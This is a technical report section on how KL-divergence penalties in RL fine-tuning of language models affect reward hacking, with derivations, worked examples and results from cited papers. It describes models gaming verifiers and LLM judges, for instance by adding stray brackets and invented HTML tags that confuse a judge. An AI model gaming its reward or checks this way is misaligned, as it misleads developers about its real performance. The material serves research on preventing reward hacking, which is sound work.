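A language model has far too many possible responses for anyone to compute the divergence exactly, so training code estimates it from samples. Let ℓ = log(π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*)) for a sampled response. There are three common estimates:

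- k1 = ℓ
- k2 = ℓ²/2
- k3 = ℓ + e^(−ℓ) − 1

The average of k1 is the divergence by definition. The average of k3 is also the divergence, because e^(−ℓ) averages 1 over samples from the policy. k3 usually varies less than k1 from sample to sample. The average of k2 is not exactly the divergence, but it is close when the policies are similar.

The estimate can enter training in two places. PPO, as used in RLHF, subtracts it from the reward and treats it as a fixed number, like any other part of the score. GRPO adds it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiates it. These are not equivalent. The divergence is an average over the policy's own samples, so changing the parameters changes both the value of each sample and how often it appears:

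∇KL = E[∇k] + E[k · ∇log π(*y*)]

Putting the estimate in the loss gives only the first term, and putting it in the reward gives only the second. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows what happens when the estimate is in the loss. Differentiating k1 gives a gradient that averages zero, so it adds noise but no penalty. Differentiating k3 gives the gradient of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). This penalty comes entirely from the extra term e^(−ℓ) − 1, which was meant only to reduce variance. Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient, even though k2 is a biased estimate.

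Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with k1 and k3 in both positions. The gradients in this table treat each response as a single choice:

| Estimate and position | Average gradient | Training in Shah and colleagues' runs |
|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | Stable |
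| k1 in the loss | Zero | Unstable |
| k3 in the reward | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | Collapsed |
| k3 in the loss | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | Stable |
| k2 in the loss | ∇KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | Not tested |

With k3 in the reward, the reversed divergence has the wrong sign, so part of the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference. This may be why those runs collapsed. The configuration with the intended gradient also produced the best models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training data. But stability may depend on the kind of model. *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) found that k3 caused severe instability and k2 worked smoothly in models that generate text by gradually filling in a whole passage.

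The early tokens in a response affect the divergence of later ones. Code that penalises each token separately in the loss ignores this effect, and Tang and Munos show that such code produces only part of the gradient at best. Two developers who report the same β may therefore be applying quite different penalties.

The k3 penalty in the loss also has a different optimum. For a single choice, it is

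π\*_rev(*y*) = β π_ref(*y*) / (λ − R(*y*))

where λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. This formula still multiplies each reference probability by a factor that depends only on the reward. With a 0/1 verifier, that property decides what happens to hacks.

### A 0/1 verifier leaves the hacked share unchanged

With a 0/1 verifier, every accepted response has a reward of 1, so the optimum multiplies the probability of every accepted response by the same factor, e^(1/β)/Z. Let p_G and p_H be the reference probabilities of a correct response and a hack on some prompt, and suppose the verifier accepts every correct response. The hacked share at the optimum is

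*q*\* = (p_H e^(1/β)/Z) / (p_G e^(1/β)/Z + p_H e^(1/β)/Z) = p_H / (p_G + p_H)

At the optimum, the hacked share of accepted responses is the same as under the reference policy, whatever the penalty coefficient β. Adjusting β changes how often the verifier accepts a response, but not the mix of accepted responses. Li and colleagues therefore describe RLVR at its optimum as a filter. The result assumes that the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability and that training reaches the exact optimum on each prompt.

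Under those assumptions, correctness rises in proportion to acceptance on every prompt, so there is no reward hacking in the sense used here. But hacks also become more common in absolute terms. The penalty does not remove hacks that the reference policy already produces.

The result holds for each prompt separately, but the hacked share pooled over all prompts can still rise. For the easy and hard prompts in the earlier example, the reference's hacked shares are about 1% and 49%. At first, most accepted responses come from the easy prompt, so the pooled share is 6.3%. With β close to zero, the policy passes almost every time on both prompts, so they count equally and the pooled share is 25%. The hacked share on each prompt is unchanged, and overall correctness has risen from 42.5% to 75%. In Li and colleagues' multiplication task, this effect alone would raise the pooled share by 5.7 percentage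 points. A developer who monitors only the pooled share could mistake this rise for reward hacking.

Li and colleagues also tested the penalty in actual training, using the version of the task in which each prompt has its own accepted wrong answer. Without a penalty, training lowered the average hacked share by 10.4 percentage points. Raising β to 0.3 prevented this fall entirely, as the filter result predicts, and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

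This happened because ordinary training takes gradient steps on shared parameters, which can raise or lower the hacked share. Li and colleagues prove that the share would stay constant throughout training if each update simply multiplied a response's probability by a function of its reward. A KL penalty pulls the share back towards its value in the reference policy, which helps if training would have made hacks more common and hurts if it would have made them rarer. The penalty cannot adapt to which of these is the case, because it depends only on the policy and the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that no method limited to that information can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct responses.

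### When the score favours the error

The filter result fails as soon as accepted responses earn different scores. The odds between two responses at the optimum are

π\*(*y*₁)/π\*(*y*₂) = [π_ref(*y*₁)/π_ref(*y*₂)] · e^((R(*y*₁) − R(*y*₂))/β)

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for training image generators, uses this formula to show how reward hacking arises. If a worse response has a higher score, the exponential factor favours it, and the advantage grows as β shrinks.

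Suppose the reference policy gives a correct answer 30% of the time, an accepted error 5% of the time and a rejected response 65% of the time. With a 0/1 verifier and β = 0.5, the weights are 0.30 × 7.39 = 2.217 for correct answers, 0.05 × 7.39 = 0.369 for accepted errors and 0.65 for rejected responses. Dividing by their sum, 3.236, gives probabilities of 68.5%, 11.4% and 20.1%.

Now suppose an LLM judge replaces the verifier. It scores accepted errors 1.0, correct answers 0.8 and everything else 0, perhaps because the errors sound more confident. The table compares the resulting optima:

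| Scoring | β | Correct | Accepted errors | Rejected | Hacked share | Divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | – | 30.0% | 5.0% | 65.0% | 14.3% | 0 |
| 0/1 verifier | 0.5 | 68.5% | 11.4% | 20.1% | 14.3% | 0.42 |
| Judge | 0.5 | 59.3% | 14.7% | 25.9% | 19.9% | 0.33 |
| Judge | 0.25 | 68.5% | 25.4% | 6.1% | 27.1% | 0.84 |
| Judge | 0.1 | 44.8% | 55.2% | 0.0% | 55.2% | 1.50 |
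| Judge | 0.05 | 9.9% | 90.1% | 0.0% | 90.1% | 2.50 |

Weakening the penalty first helps and then does harm. Differentiating the logarithm of π\* shows why:

d log π\*(*y*) / d(1/β) = R(*y*) − E[R]

Weakening the penalty makes a response more likely only while the response scores above the policy's average. Correct answers score 0.8, so they gain probability until the average reaches 0.8, at β ≈ 0.25. At lower β, they lose probability to the errors. The average score keeps rising as β falls, from 0.62 at β = 0.5 to 0.98 at β = 0.05, so a developer who chose β by the judge's score would choose the worst policy in the table.

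The form of the penalty also affects the hacked share. If we again treat each response as a single choice, putting k3 in the loss raises the share at β = 0.5 from 19.9% to 31.8%.

The judge in this example is only slightly wrong, since it ranks both kinds of accepted response far above the rest. But its effect on the policy depends on the difference in scores divided by β. A score advantage of 0.2 multiplies the odds of an error by 1.5 at β = 0.5 and by 55 at β = 0.05. A developer can't tell whether a given β is safe without some idea of how much the judge overrates the errors it scores highest.

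### How much hacking a given divergence allows

The divergence does limit hacking directly, even if training never reaches the optimum. Suppose the reference hacks with probability *h*₀ and the trained policy with probability *h*. Sorting all responses into two groups, hacks and everything else, cannot increase the divergence, so

*h* log(*h*/*h*₀) + (1 − *h*) log((1 − *h*)/(1 − *h*₀)) ≤ KL(π‖π_ref)

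This gives the highest rate of hacking possible at a given divergence:

| Hacking by the reference | At most, with 0.1 nats | At most, with 1 nat |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 22% |
| 5% | 17% | 56% |

The limit is useful only if the reference rarely hacks and the divergence stays small. At one nat, a hack that the reference produces once in a thousand responses can become a fifth of the output. The limit also applies to every other change in behaviour, so a policy held to 0.1 nats can't learn much that is useful either. If the reference solves a problem 5% of the time, this policy can solve it at most 17% of the time.

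A fixed β doesn't guarantee a small divergence from the reference. The optimal policy must score at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, so its penalty can't exceed its gain in reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the divergence is therefore at most 1/β, which is 100 nats at β = 0.01. A policy that always gives one particular hack, which the reference gives once in a million responses, has a divergence of only 13.8 nats.

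### Rewards with heavy tails

For some rewards, even a tiny divergence guarantees nothing about the proxy reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied proxy rewards that equal the true utility plus an error. Their results depend on how quickly extreme rewards become rare under the reference policy. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above *t* falls more slowly than any exponential, which means that

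e^(*at*) · P(R > *t*) → ∞ as *t* → ∞, for every *a* > 0

If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed, some policy has an average reward as high as one likes and a divergence as close to zero as one likes. The proof constructs such a policy. It picks a high threshold *t* and raises the probability of rewards above *t* to *c*/*t*, for some constant *c*. These responses are rare, but each is worth more than *t*, so together they add at least about *c* to the average. The divergence is at most about

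(*c*/*t*) · log(1/P(R > *t*))

With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than *t*, so the divergence shrinks to zero as the threshold rises.

Suppose, for example, that P(R > *t*) = 1/*t*³. Rewards above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them 1% of the time raises the average reward by at least about 10, at a divergence of 0.15 nats. With a threshold of a million, the policy needs such responses only once in 100,000 samples for the same gain, and the divergence is 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(R > *t*) = e^(−*t*), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 nats at either threshold.

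Kwa and colleagues call the result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If the true utility is light-tailed, a tiny divergence from the reference can barely change its average, so the policy earns an enormous proxy reward but is no more useful than the reference. The formula for the optimum also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed. Z, the reference's average of e^(R/β), is then infinite, so no optimum exists at any β.

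This doesn't prove that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the reward and the divergence would both grow, in which case utility might grow too. They worry more about set-ups that hold the divergence near a fixed target, where utility has a ceiling but the policy can keep raising its reward by making rare hacks more extreme.

Kwa and colleagues also show that if the utility and the error are independent and both light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, then the utility of the optimum grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a demanding assumption. In the judge example above, the rewards are bounded and therefore light-tailed, but a high score from the judge is more likely to be an error, and utility falls as β shrinks. Kwa and colleagues suspect that a similar dependence explains over-optimisation in RLHF with reward models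 whose tails look light.

The two reward models the researchers tested looked light-tailed. The researchers scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat with one of them, Starling 7B-alpha. Most of the distributions were close to normal, though Starling's scores for random text were ambiguous. The researchers then searched for sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best one 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by less than 0.03 at a divergence of 13 nats, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the possible text, so it can't rule out rare sequences with extreme scores.

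RLVR with rewards of 0 and 1 avoids this failure because bounded rewards have no heavy tail. The failure can occur with reward models whose scores are unbounded, and in tasks scored by a quantity such as profit or speed.

### A bound from the chi-squared divergence

*Correlated Proxies* replaces the KL divergence with one that grows much faster when the policy makes rare responses common. For a single response to a prompt, the chi-squared divergence is

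χ²(π‖π_ref) = E[π(*y*)/π_ref(*y*) − 1], with *y* sampled from π

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability under the reference, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, minus 1. If a response is 1,000 times more likely under the policy than under the reference, its term is about 7 in the KL average and 999 in the chi-squared average.

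The paper assumes that the proxy and the true reward have a positive correlation ρ over the reference policy's behaviour. It then proves that

ΔR_true/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [ΔR_proxy/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)]

where Δ is the change in average reward from the reference to the new policy, and σ is the standard deviation under the reference. If the right-hand side is positive, the true reward has improved.

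To derive the bound, we first shift and scale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. A policy can exploit this remainder, but by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's average by at most √χ². Subtracting the remainder's largest possible contribution from the average proxy reward and dividing by ρ gives a minimum for the average true reward.

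The example with 30% correct answers shows how informative the bound can be. For the 0/1 verifier, the correlation is 0.89, and the policy at β = 0.5 has a chi-squared divergence of 0.89. The bound guarantees at least 56.5% correctness, and the actual value is 68.5%. For the judge, the correlation is 0.84. At β = 0.1, the bound guarantees 44.2%, and the actual value is 44.8%. At β = 0.05, the bound guarantees only 9.2%, and the actual value is 9.9%, so both are below the reference policy's 30%.

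The theorem leads to a different training objective:

maximise E[R_proxy] − λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy √(1 − ρ²)

Unlike β, the coefficient λ follows from the quality of the proxy. As *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) explains, the policy should stay closer to the reference when the correlation is weak. But calculating the correlation, ρ, requires true rewards for a sample of the reference's responses, which a verifier can't provide. The theorem also requires that the policy never does anything the reference would never do, and that both rewards have finite variance. Finite variance is a weaker condition than a light tail. With P(R > *t*) = 1/*t*³, the policy that produced rewards above 1,000 in 1% of its responses had a KL divergence of 0.15 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any policy can improve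 on the reference. At worst, the best policy under the new objective is the reference itself.

For tasks with many steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the divergence to occupancy measures. A policy's occupancy measure is the distribution of situations it encounters and actions it takes in them, with later steps usually counting for less. Comparing only the actions can miss large differences in the situations they lead to. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave slightly less insulin than the reference at each step because the proxy reward put too much weight on cost. These small differences moved the patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range. The paper proves that almost no penalty on action distributions alone can give a general lower bound on the true reward.

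In that simulation, the reference policy had a true reward of −72.6 (in thousands), and the best KL penalty on actions gave −73.4. Penalising the occupancy measure raised the true reward to −47.6 with chi-squared and −48.9 with KL, so nearly all the improvement came from comparing situations as well as actions. In the RLHF experiment, which used a larger reward model in place of the true reward, the reference policy scored 16.37, the best KL penalty 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The difference between the two penalties is smaller than the variation between the KL runs, so it is weak evidence that chi-squared is better for language models.

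For a model that gives one response to one prompt, the occupancy measure is the distribution of responses, so the distinction disappears. It matters for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where a small change in an early action can lead to situations that the reference policy rarely encountered. But occupancy measures are harder to work with. Training code can calculate an action's probability directly, but it has to estimate the occupancy ratio with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart.

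## When a KL penalty helps and what it costs

Researchers first used KL penalties on language models to protect loose verifiers. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts, using a reward model fitted to people's choices between pairs of summaries. They subtracted a KL penalty from each reward to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its summaries similar to those in the reward model's training data.

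They then trained policies with a range of β values and asked people to compare the resulting summaries with human-written ones. Light training against the reward model improved the summaries. With heavier training, people liked the summaries less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were negatively correlated with human preferences.

A KL penalty can keep a model's text natural without keeping the model on its intended goal. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a coding error that flipped the sign of the reward. That would usually produce incoherent text, but the same error also flipped the sign of the KL term, and the model stayed close to natural language while it learned to express negative sentiment.

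### Is it more than early stopping?

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true reward changes with divergence. Human labels are expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. The researchers trained smaller reward models on its preferences, then trained policies against those. As a policy moved away from the reference, its gold score rose and then fell. If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, the curve was close to

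gold score = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

where *a* and *b* are fitted constants and the reference policy scores 0. Differentiating puts the peak at *d* = e^(*a*/*b* − 1). The score returns to zero at *d* = e^(*a*/*b*), which is e times as far out. In terms of the divergence itself, a policy that goes about 7.4 times too far (e²) has lost everything it gained. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*, so their peak came later. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence.

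Adding a KL penalty did not change this curve. At a given divergence, penalised policies had a higher proxy score but no higher gold score. The penalty only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues therefore left it out of their other experiments, though they warned that the result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

Some evidence now suggests that the penalty can do more than early stopping alone. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained Qwen2.5 models to follow general instructions and stopped every run early. Adding a penalty raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's win rate against the comparison answers from 21.7% to 27.6%, and the 3-billion-parameter model's from 44.2% to 52.8%. Early stopping alone can't explain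 these gains, since every run used it. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, though, because the researchers searched for the best β at each model size, while the unpenalised runs had no equivalent setting to tune.

### Why reasoning models dropped it

*DAPO* (2025), an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, removed the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. Its reward was also much harder to exploit than a reward model. A correct final answer earned 1 and anything else earned −1, and the developers had rewritten the problems so that every answer was an integer, which is easy to check. If hardly any accepted answers are wrong, there is little reward hacking for a penalty to prevent, and the penalty can still slow learning.

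The argument is reasonable, but *DAPO* offers little direct evidence for it. The system scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 30% for plain GRPO. The published breakdown divides that gain among five other changes and doesn't isolate the effect of removing the penalty.

Dropping the KL penalty became more common anyway. *Olmo 3* (2025) cites *DAPO* and the report on GLM-4.5, another large open model, as precedents, and reports that removing the penalty allows freer updates and did not lead to over-optimisation or instability. That is hard to accept for all of OLMo 3's training, which went beyond mathematics, because OLMo 3 models trained with RLVR showed signs of gaming their checks in instruction following and on the train puzzles, as described earlier. Neither finding shows that a KL penalty would have helped, since nobody trained a penalised version for comparison.

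Developers sometimes drop the penalty because they lack the memory for the frozen second copy of the model that it needs. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a model for science and mathematics problems, was trained without the penalty because its developers could not fit both copies into the memory of their two H100 processors. But Ackermann and colleagues cite Kimi K2, whose developers kept the penalty for stability.

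### Collapse with and without a penalty

Some of the evidence for the KL penalty shows that it stabilises training, not that it prevents reward hacking. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO collapsed without a KL term when rewards were rare and came only at the end of a task. That term measured the distance from the recent policy that had generated the samples, so it steadied repeated updates on the same data but would not have stopped a slow drift towards a hack.

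A KL penalty towards a fixed reference model doesn't guarantee stable training. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) rewarded models for their own certainty, with no outside check on the code. Responses became shorter and less varied. A penalty with β = 0.005 delayed this collapse but did not prevent it.

*Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) explains how a penalty can fail completely. If wrong answers cost points and "I don't know" costs nothing, a model can learn to abstain on every question. Let *a* be the probability of abstaining and *v* = log(*a*/(1 − *a*)) the parameter that controls it, with *v*₀ its value in the reference. Differentiating the divergence between the two abstention probabilities gives

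dKL/d*v* = *a*(1 − *a*)(*v* − *v*₀)

Suppose the reference abstains on 10% of questions. When the policy abstains on 50%, the KL penalty's gradient pulls it back towards the reference with strength 0.55β. At 99.9%, the policy is much further from the reference, but the pull is about 60 times weaker, at 0.009β. The reward gradient also vanishes because it contains the same factor *a*(1 − *a*). In the paper's experiments, a 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped answering questions that it could still solve, and both gradients measured zero. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually escaped this state.

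### The same problems with a rule and with a judge

Ackermann and colleagues ran the most useful comparison for deciding when a KL penalty is worthwhile, because they changed the verifier and kept the task fixed. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a dataset of primary-school maths word problems, using a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation.

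A response could earn up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for format, such as putting the answer inside the right tags. In one condition, a rule compared the final answer with the correct one. In the other, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct judged correctness on a scale from 1 to 5, rescaled to a maximum of 2 points. The judge's prompt included the correct answer, so in principle it only had to compare the response's answer with that one. The table gives accuracy on test problems, with the standard deviation over three runs for the smaller model. The paper gives no spread for the larger model.

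| Verifier | Model | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1 ± 0.3% | 44.2 ± 1.2% |
| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7 ± 3.8% | 24.2 ± 1.7% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the rule, the smaller model did about 8 points worse when it had the penalty, and the larger model did almost the same either way. With the judge, the larger model ended up far worse than before training unless it had a penalty. In the smaller model's runs without a penalty, the judge's score climbed steeply, but accuracy peaked early. The model had learned to add extra brackets and made-up HTML tags that confused the judge.

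A penalty helps when the verifier is loose and hurts when it is tight. The larger model reached 55.5% with a judge and a penalty, but 72.9% with a rule and no penalty. Where a good rule exists, using it helps much more than adding a penalty to a weak judge.

The evidence for the lesson is weaker than the table suggests. With the judge, the smaller model gained only 3.5 points from the penalty, about one standard deviation across its unpenalised runs, so the case for the penalty here rests mainly on one result for one model. The researchers also took β = 0.05 from their RLHF experiments without tuning it for GSM8K, and a smaller value might have hurt the smaller model less. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (Lian, 2025) found that the effect of β on reasoning was not monotonic, so judging the penalty by a single setting is risky. Both models are also very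 small by current standards. The smaller one started at 3% accuracy, so it probably had to learn the answer format as well as better arithmetic, and a penalty makes both harder to learn.

### Which hacks a penalty can stop

A larger experiment contradicts the result with the judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B against a judge based on Qwen3-14B that gave scores without reasoning first, using either no KL penalty or a penalty with β set to 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 or 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed similar reward hacking in every case.

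One possible explanation is that a penalty only works against hacks that are very unlikely under the reference. At the optimum, a score advantage of Δ multiplies the odds of a hack by e^(Δ/β). With Δ = 2 and β = 0.05, that factor is e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Suppose a hack requires ten strange tokens in a row, each with a 2% probability under the reference. The whole sequence then has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁷, which roughly cancels the advantage. If the hack required twenty such tokens, its probability would remain negligible. But confident, fluent and wrong prose might appear in one of every hundred responses from the reference, and no reasonable β would suppress it if the judge scored it that much higher.

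The reference model is unlikely to write surplus brackets and invented tags, so the penalty had a good chance of preventing them. If the 8-billion-parameter model's hacks looked more like ordinary answers, that would explain both results. This is a conjecture, because the two experiments also differ in their tasks, judges and models. Still, finding some hacks and calculating how likely the reference model is to write them would be a quick check before relying on a penalty.

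### Speed, exploration and diversity

Image generation provides the clearest measurements of how much a KL penalty limits gains on the task. He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with a reward for drawing the requested objects in the right number and arrangement. They also measured image quality with HPSv3, a model of human preferences that wasn't used in training. After 2,000 steps without a penalty, the task score had risen from 0.63 to 0.94, but the quality score had fallen from 9.70 to 6.91. With a KL penalty (β = 0.01), the quality score rose to 10.17, but the task score reached only 0.81.

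In another experiment, a strong penalty also slowed the discovery of new abilities, though a mild one had almost no effect. The researchers trained the model to draw between one and nine objects and then asked for ten. The original model succeeded 1% of the time. The success rate rose to 28% after training without a penalty, 27% with a mild penalty (β = 0.01), and only 9% with a strong one (β = 0.04).

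By contrast, the penalty preserved diversity. He and colleagues measured how much images generated from the same prompt differed from each other. This measure fell from 21.84 to 15.91 without a penalty, but only to 21.73 with β = 0.01. Stiennon and colleagues' first reason for the penalty therefore seems sound, at least for images. But *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward itself causes collapse onto a few outcomes, even with careful tuning. On this view, the penalty counters the collapse without removing its cause.

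Developers can also protect diversity without a reference policy. Clipping usually limits the rise in a token's probability to 20% of its current value in each round of updates. This favours tokens that are already common, because a token at 1% can reach only about 1.2%, while a token at 90% can rise to 100%. *DAPO* raised the upper limit to 28%, which let rare tokens gain more probability and kept the responses more varied. A higher limit can therefore replace the KL penalty as a way to preserve diversity, but it does not keep the policy where a flawed verifier is accurate.

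### Reversing the divergence

The direction of the divergence also affects diversity. The usual penalty, KL(π‖π_ref), averages over the policy's own responses, so it charges very little for responses that the policy has stopped giving. The reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π), averages over the reference's responses and charges heavily for losing any of them. Two simple changes show the difference:

| Change in the policy | KL(π‖π_ref) | KL(π_ref‖π) |
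|---|---|---|
| One of two equally common answers falls to one in a million | 0.69 nats | 6.2 nats |
| A one-in-a-million answer rises to one half | 6.2 nats | 0.69 nats |

The reversed divergence better preserves answers the reference already gives, but it penalises new ones only lightly, whether they are discoveries or hacks. A developer whose verifier is hard to exploit, and who mainly worries about losing variety, might prefer it. When the verifier is easy to exploit, the usual direction protects better against hacks that the reference almost never produces. Many developers may have chosen the reversed divergence without noticing, because GRPO's usual k3 penalty follows its gradient.

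### Moving the reference

A fixed reference becomes a worse guide as the policy improves, and the penalty can grow until it dominates the reward. Reference resets address this by replacing the reference with a copy of the current policy every few hundred steps.

In theory, this should be the same as using a weaker penalty. Each round multiplies the probabilities by e^(R/β), so after *k* rounds that reach their optimum, the policy is

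π_*k*(*y*) ∝ π_ref(*y*) e^(*k*R(*y*)/β)

which is the optimum for a coefficient of β/*k*. Five rounds at β = 0.3 should therefore match a single run at β = 0.06. Ackermann and colleagues tested this on the Reddit summaries with a gold reward model and Pythia 1B, a small open model. The proxy rewards were indeed similar, but the gold score was much higher with resets. Gradually lowering β helped too, though less.

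Resets raised the share of summaries that the gold model rated above human-written ones from 62.2% to 78.1% for Pythia 1B, and from 54.1% to 70.2% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. But for Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share was 82.0% with resets and 82.5% without. In the experiments on general instructions, resets beat a fixed reference only at the smallest of the three model sizes.

The researchers think resets help because of the path that training takes. After each reset, the gradient is large and the reward rises quickly. Once the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the policy's responses, so the next round starts from a region where the reward is more reliable. This only works if each round continues well after the reward stops rising, so training with resets takes many more steps.

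Resets also remove the fixed reference that made the penalty safe. If the policy has learned a hack before a reset, the new reference contains the hack, and the penalty then helps preserve it. A developer who uses resets with a loose verifier would benefit from auditing the policy before each one.

### Penalising only doubtful rewards

GARDO, a method from He et al., combines resets with a more selective penalty, applied only to samples whose reward looks suspicious. For each image, it calculates the share of the batch that the image beats on the training reward, then subtracts the average share it beats according to two other reward models. An image that beats 95% of the batch on the training reward but an average of only 35% according to the other two has a gap of 0.60. GARDO penalises the samples with the largest gaps, around 10% of the batch. It also gives extra credit to good images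 that differ from the others for the same prompt.

GARDO learned to draw the right objects as fast as the unpenalised model, scoring 0.95 after 2,000 steps, and raised diversity to 24.95. It also drew ten objects correctly 38% of the time, more than any other method tested. It recovered most of the lost quality, scoring 9.27 compared with the unpenalised model's 6.91, but still scored below both the original model and the one with the ordinary penalty.

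GARDO needs other reward models whose mistakes differ from those of the training reward. If every model overrates the same hack, the gap between their scores is small and the method doesn't penalise the hack. Two of the five quality measures in the evaluation were also the models that GARDO used to find suspicious images, so HPSv3 is a fairer test than the average of all five. All the experiments used image generators. For a language model, judges from different developers might serve as the other reward models, though similar training data could lead them to make similar mistakes.

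### Regularising the gradient

Ackermann and colleagues' own proposal replaces the KL penalty altogether. Gradient regularisation penalises the size of the policy gradient instead of the distance from a reference:

maximise J(π) − γ‖∇J(π)‖²

where γ sets the strength. The idea is that hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward. If a few brackets turn a low score into a high one, two responses of nearly equal merit have very different rewards, and at least one of those rewards must be wrong. A penalty on the gradient steers training towards flatter regions, where small changes in the policy make little difference to the score.

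Calculating the exact penalty would require second derivatives, which take a lot of compute for a large model, so the method estimates it. It calculates the gradient, takes a tiny step along it, calculates the gradient again on the same responses, and divides the difference between the two gradients by the step size. In one set-up, this raised the time for each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, a small increase compared with the 7.4 seconds spent generating the responses.

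On GSM8K, gradient regularisation gave the best results in all four settings. With the rule, the smaller model reached 56.2% and the larger one 75.7%. With the judge, they reached 41.0% and 67.8%, compared with 24.2% and 55.5% under the KL penalty. Part of this advantage may come from tuning. The researchers tried two learning rates for gradient regularisation and for unregularised training, and the higher one worked better for gradient regularisation, but they report no such search for the KL penalty on this task.

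The method also helped where no single check was faulty. With the rule-based reward on GSM8K, unregularised training concentrated on the format points, which were easier to earn, at the expense of accuracy. Gradient regularisation gave slightly worse formatting and more correct answers. Ackermann and colleagues saw a related pattern on MATH, a harder set of problems, when they grouped the questions by the model's accuracy before training:

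| Accuracy before training (range) | Before training | Unregularised, step 250 | Unregularised, step 1,000 | Gradient regularisation, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 11.7% | 15.2% | 14.3% | 16.2% |
| 20–40% | 31.9% | 39.0% | 37.6% | 41.8% |
| 40–60% | 49.1% | 57.7% | 56.2% | 58.7% |
| 60–80% | 68.0% | 76.2% | 73.9% | 76.5% |
| Over 80% | 83.0% | 87.0% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

After step 250, unregularised training kept improving only on the easiest questions. The researchers call this a form of reward hacking. Under this report's definition, it is a weaker failure because every group of questions still finished above its starting point. No run used a KL penalty, so the experiment can't show whether one would have prevented the decline.

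Gradient regularisation is not always the best choice. With the most accurate of three reward models for general instructions, resets won 42.4% of comparisons and gradient regularisation won 40.2%. In single runs on the Reddit summaries, the win rate for Pythia 1B ranged from 47.6% to 58.4% depending on the coefficient γ, so γ needs tuning, as β does.

The proof behind the method assumes continuous actions and a true reward that changes smoothly between similar responses. The smoothness assumption can fail in mathematics, where changing one digit can turn a right answer into a wrong one. More importantly, Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the method may favour an optimum that is flat but wrong, although they did not observe this.

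A loose verifier could easily have a flat optimum at a hack. For a 0/1 verifier, the policy gradient contains the factor *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of acceptance, so it shrinks to zero as acceptance approaches 100%, whether the accepted responses are correct or hacks. Gradient regularisation is well suited to a judge that odd brackets can confuse, because that judge's reward has sharp peaks. But a verifier that never checks for padding accepts padded answers of every kind, so the reward would look perfectly flat around a policy that always pads.

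## Capping and flattening the reward

A KL penalty leaves the verifier's scores unchanged and penalises the policy for moving away from the reference model. A developer can also transform each score before the policy trains on it, so that an extremely high score gives little more reward than a good one. This suits reward models and LLM judges, whose highest scores are often their least reliable. It takes almost no extra compute, but it adds no information about which responses are correct.

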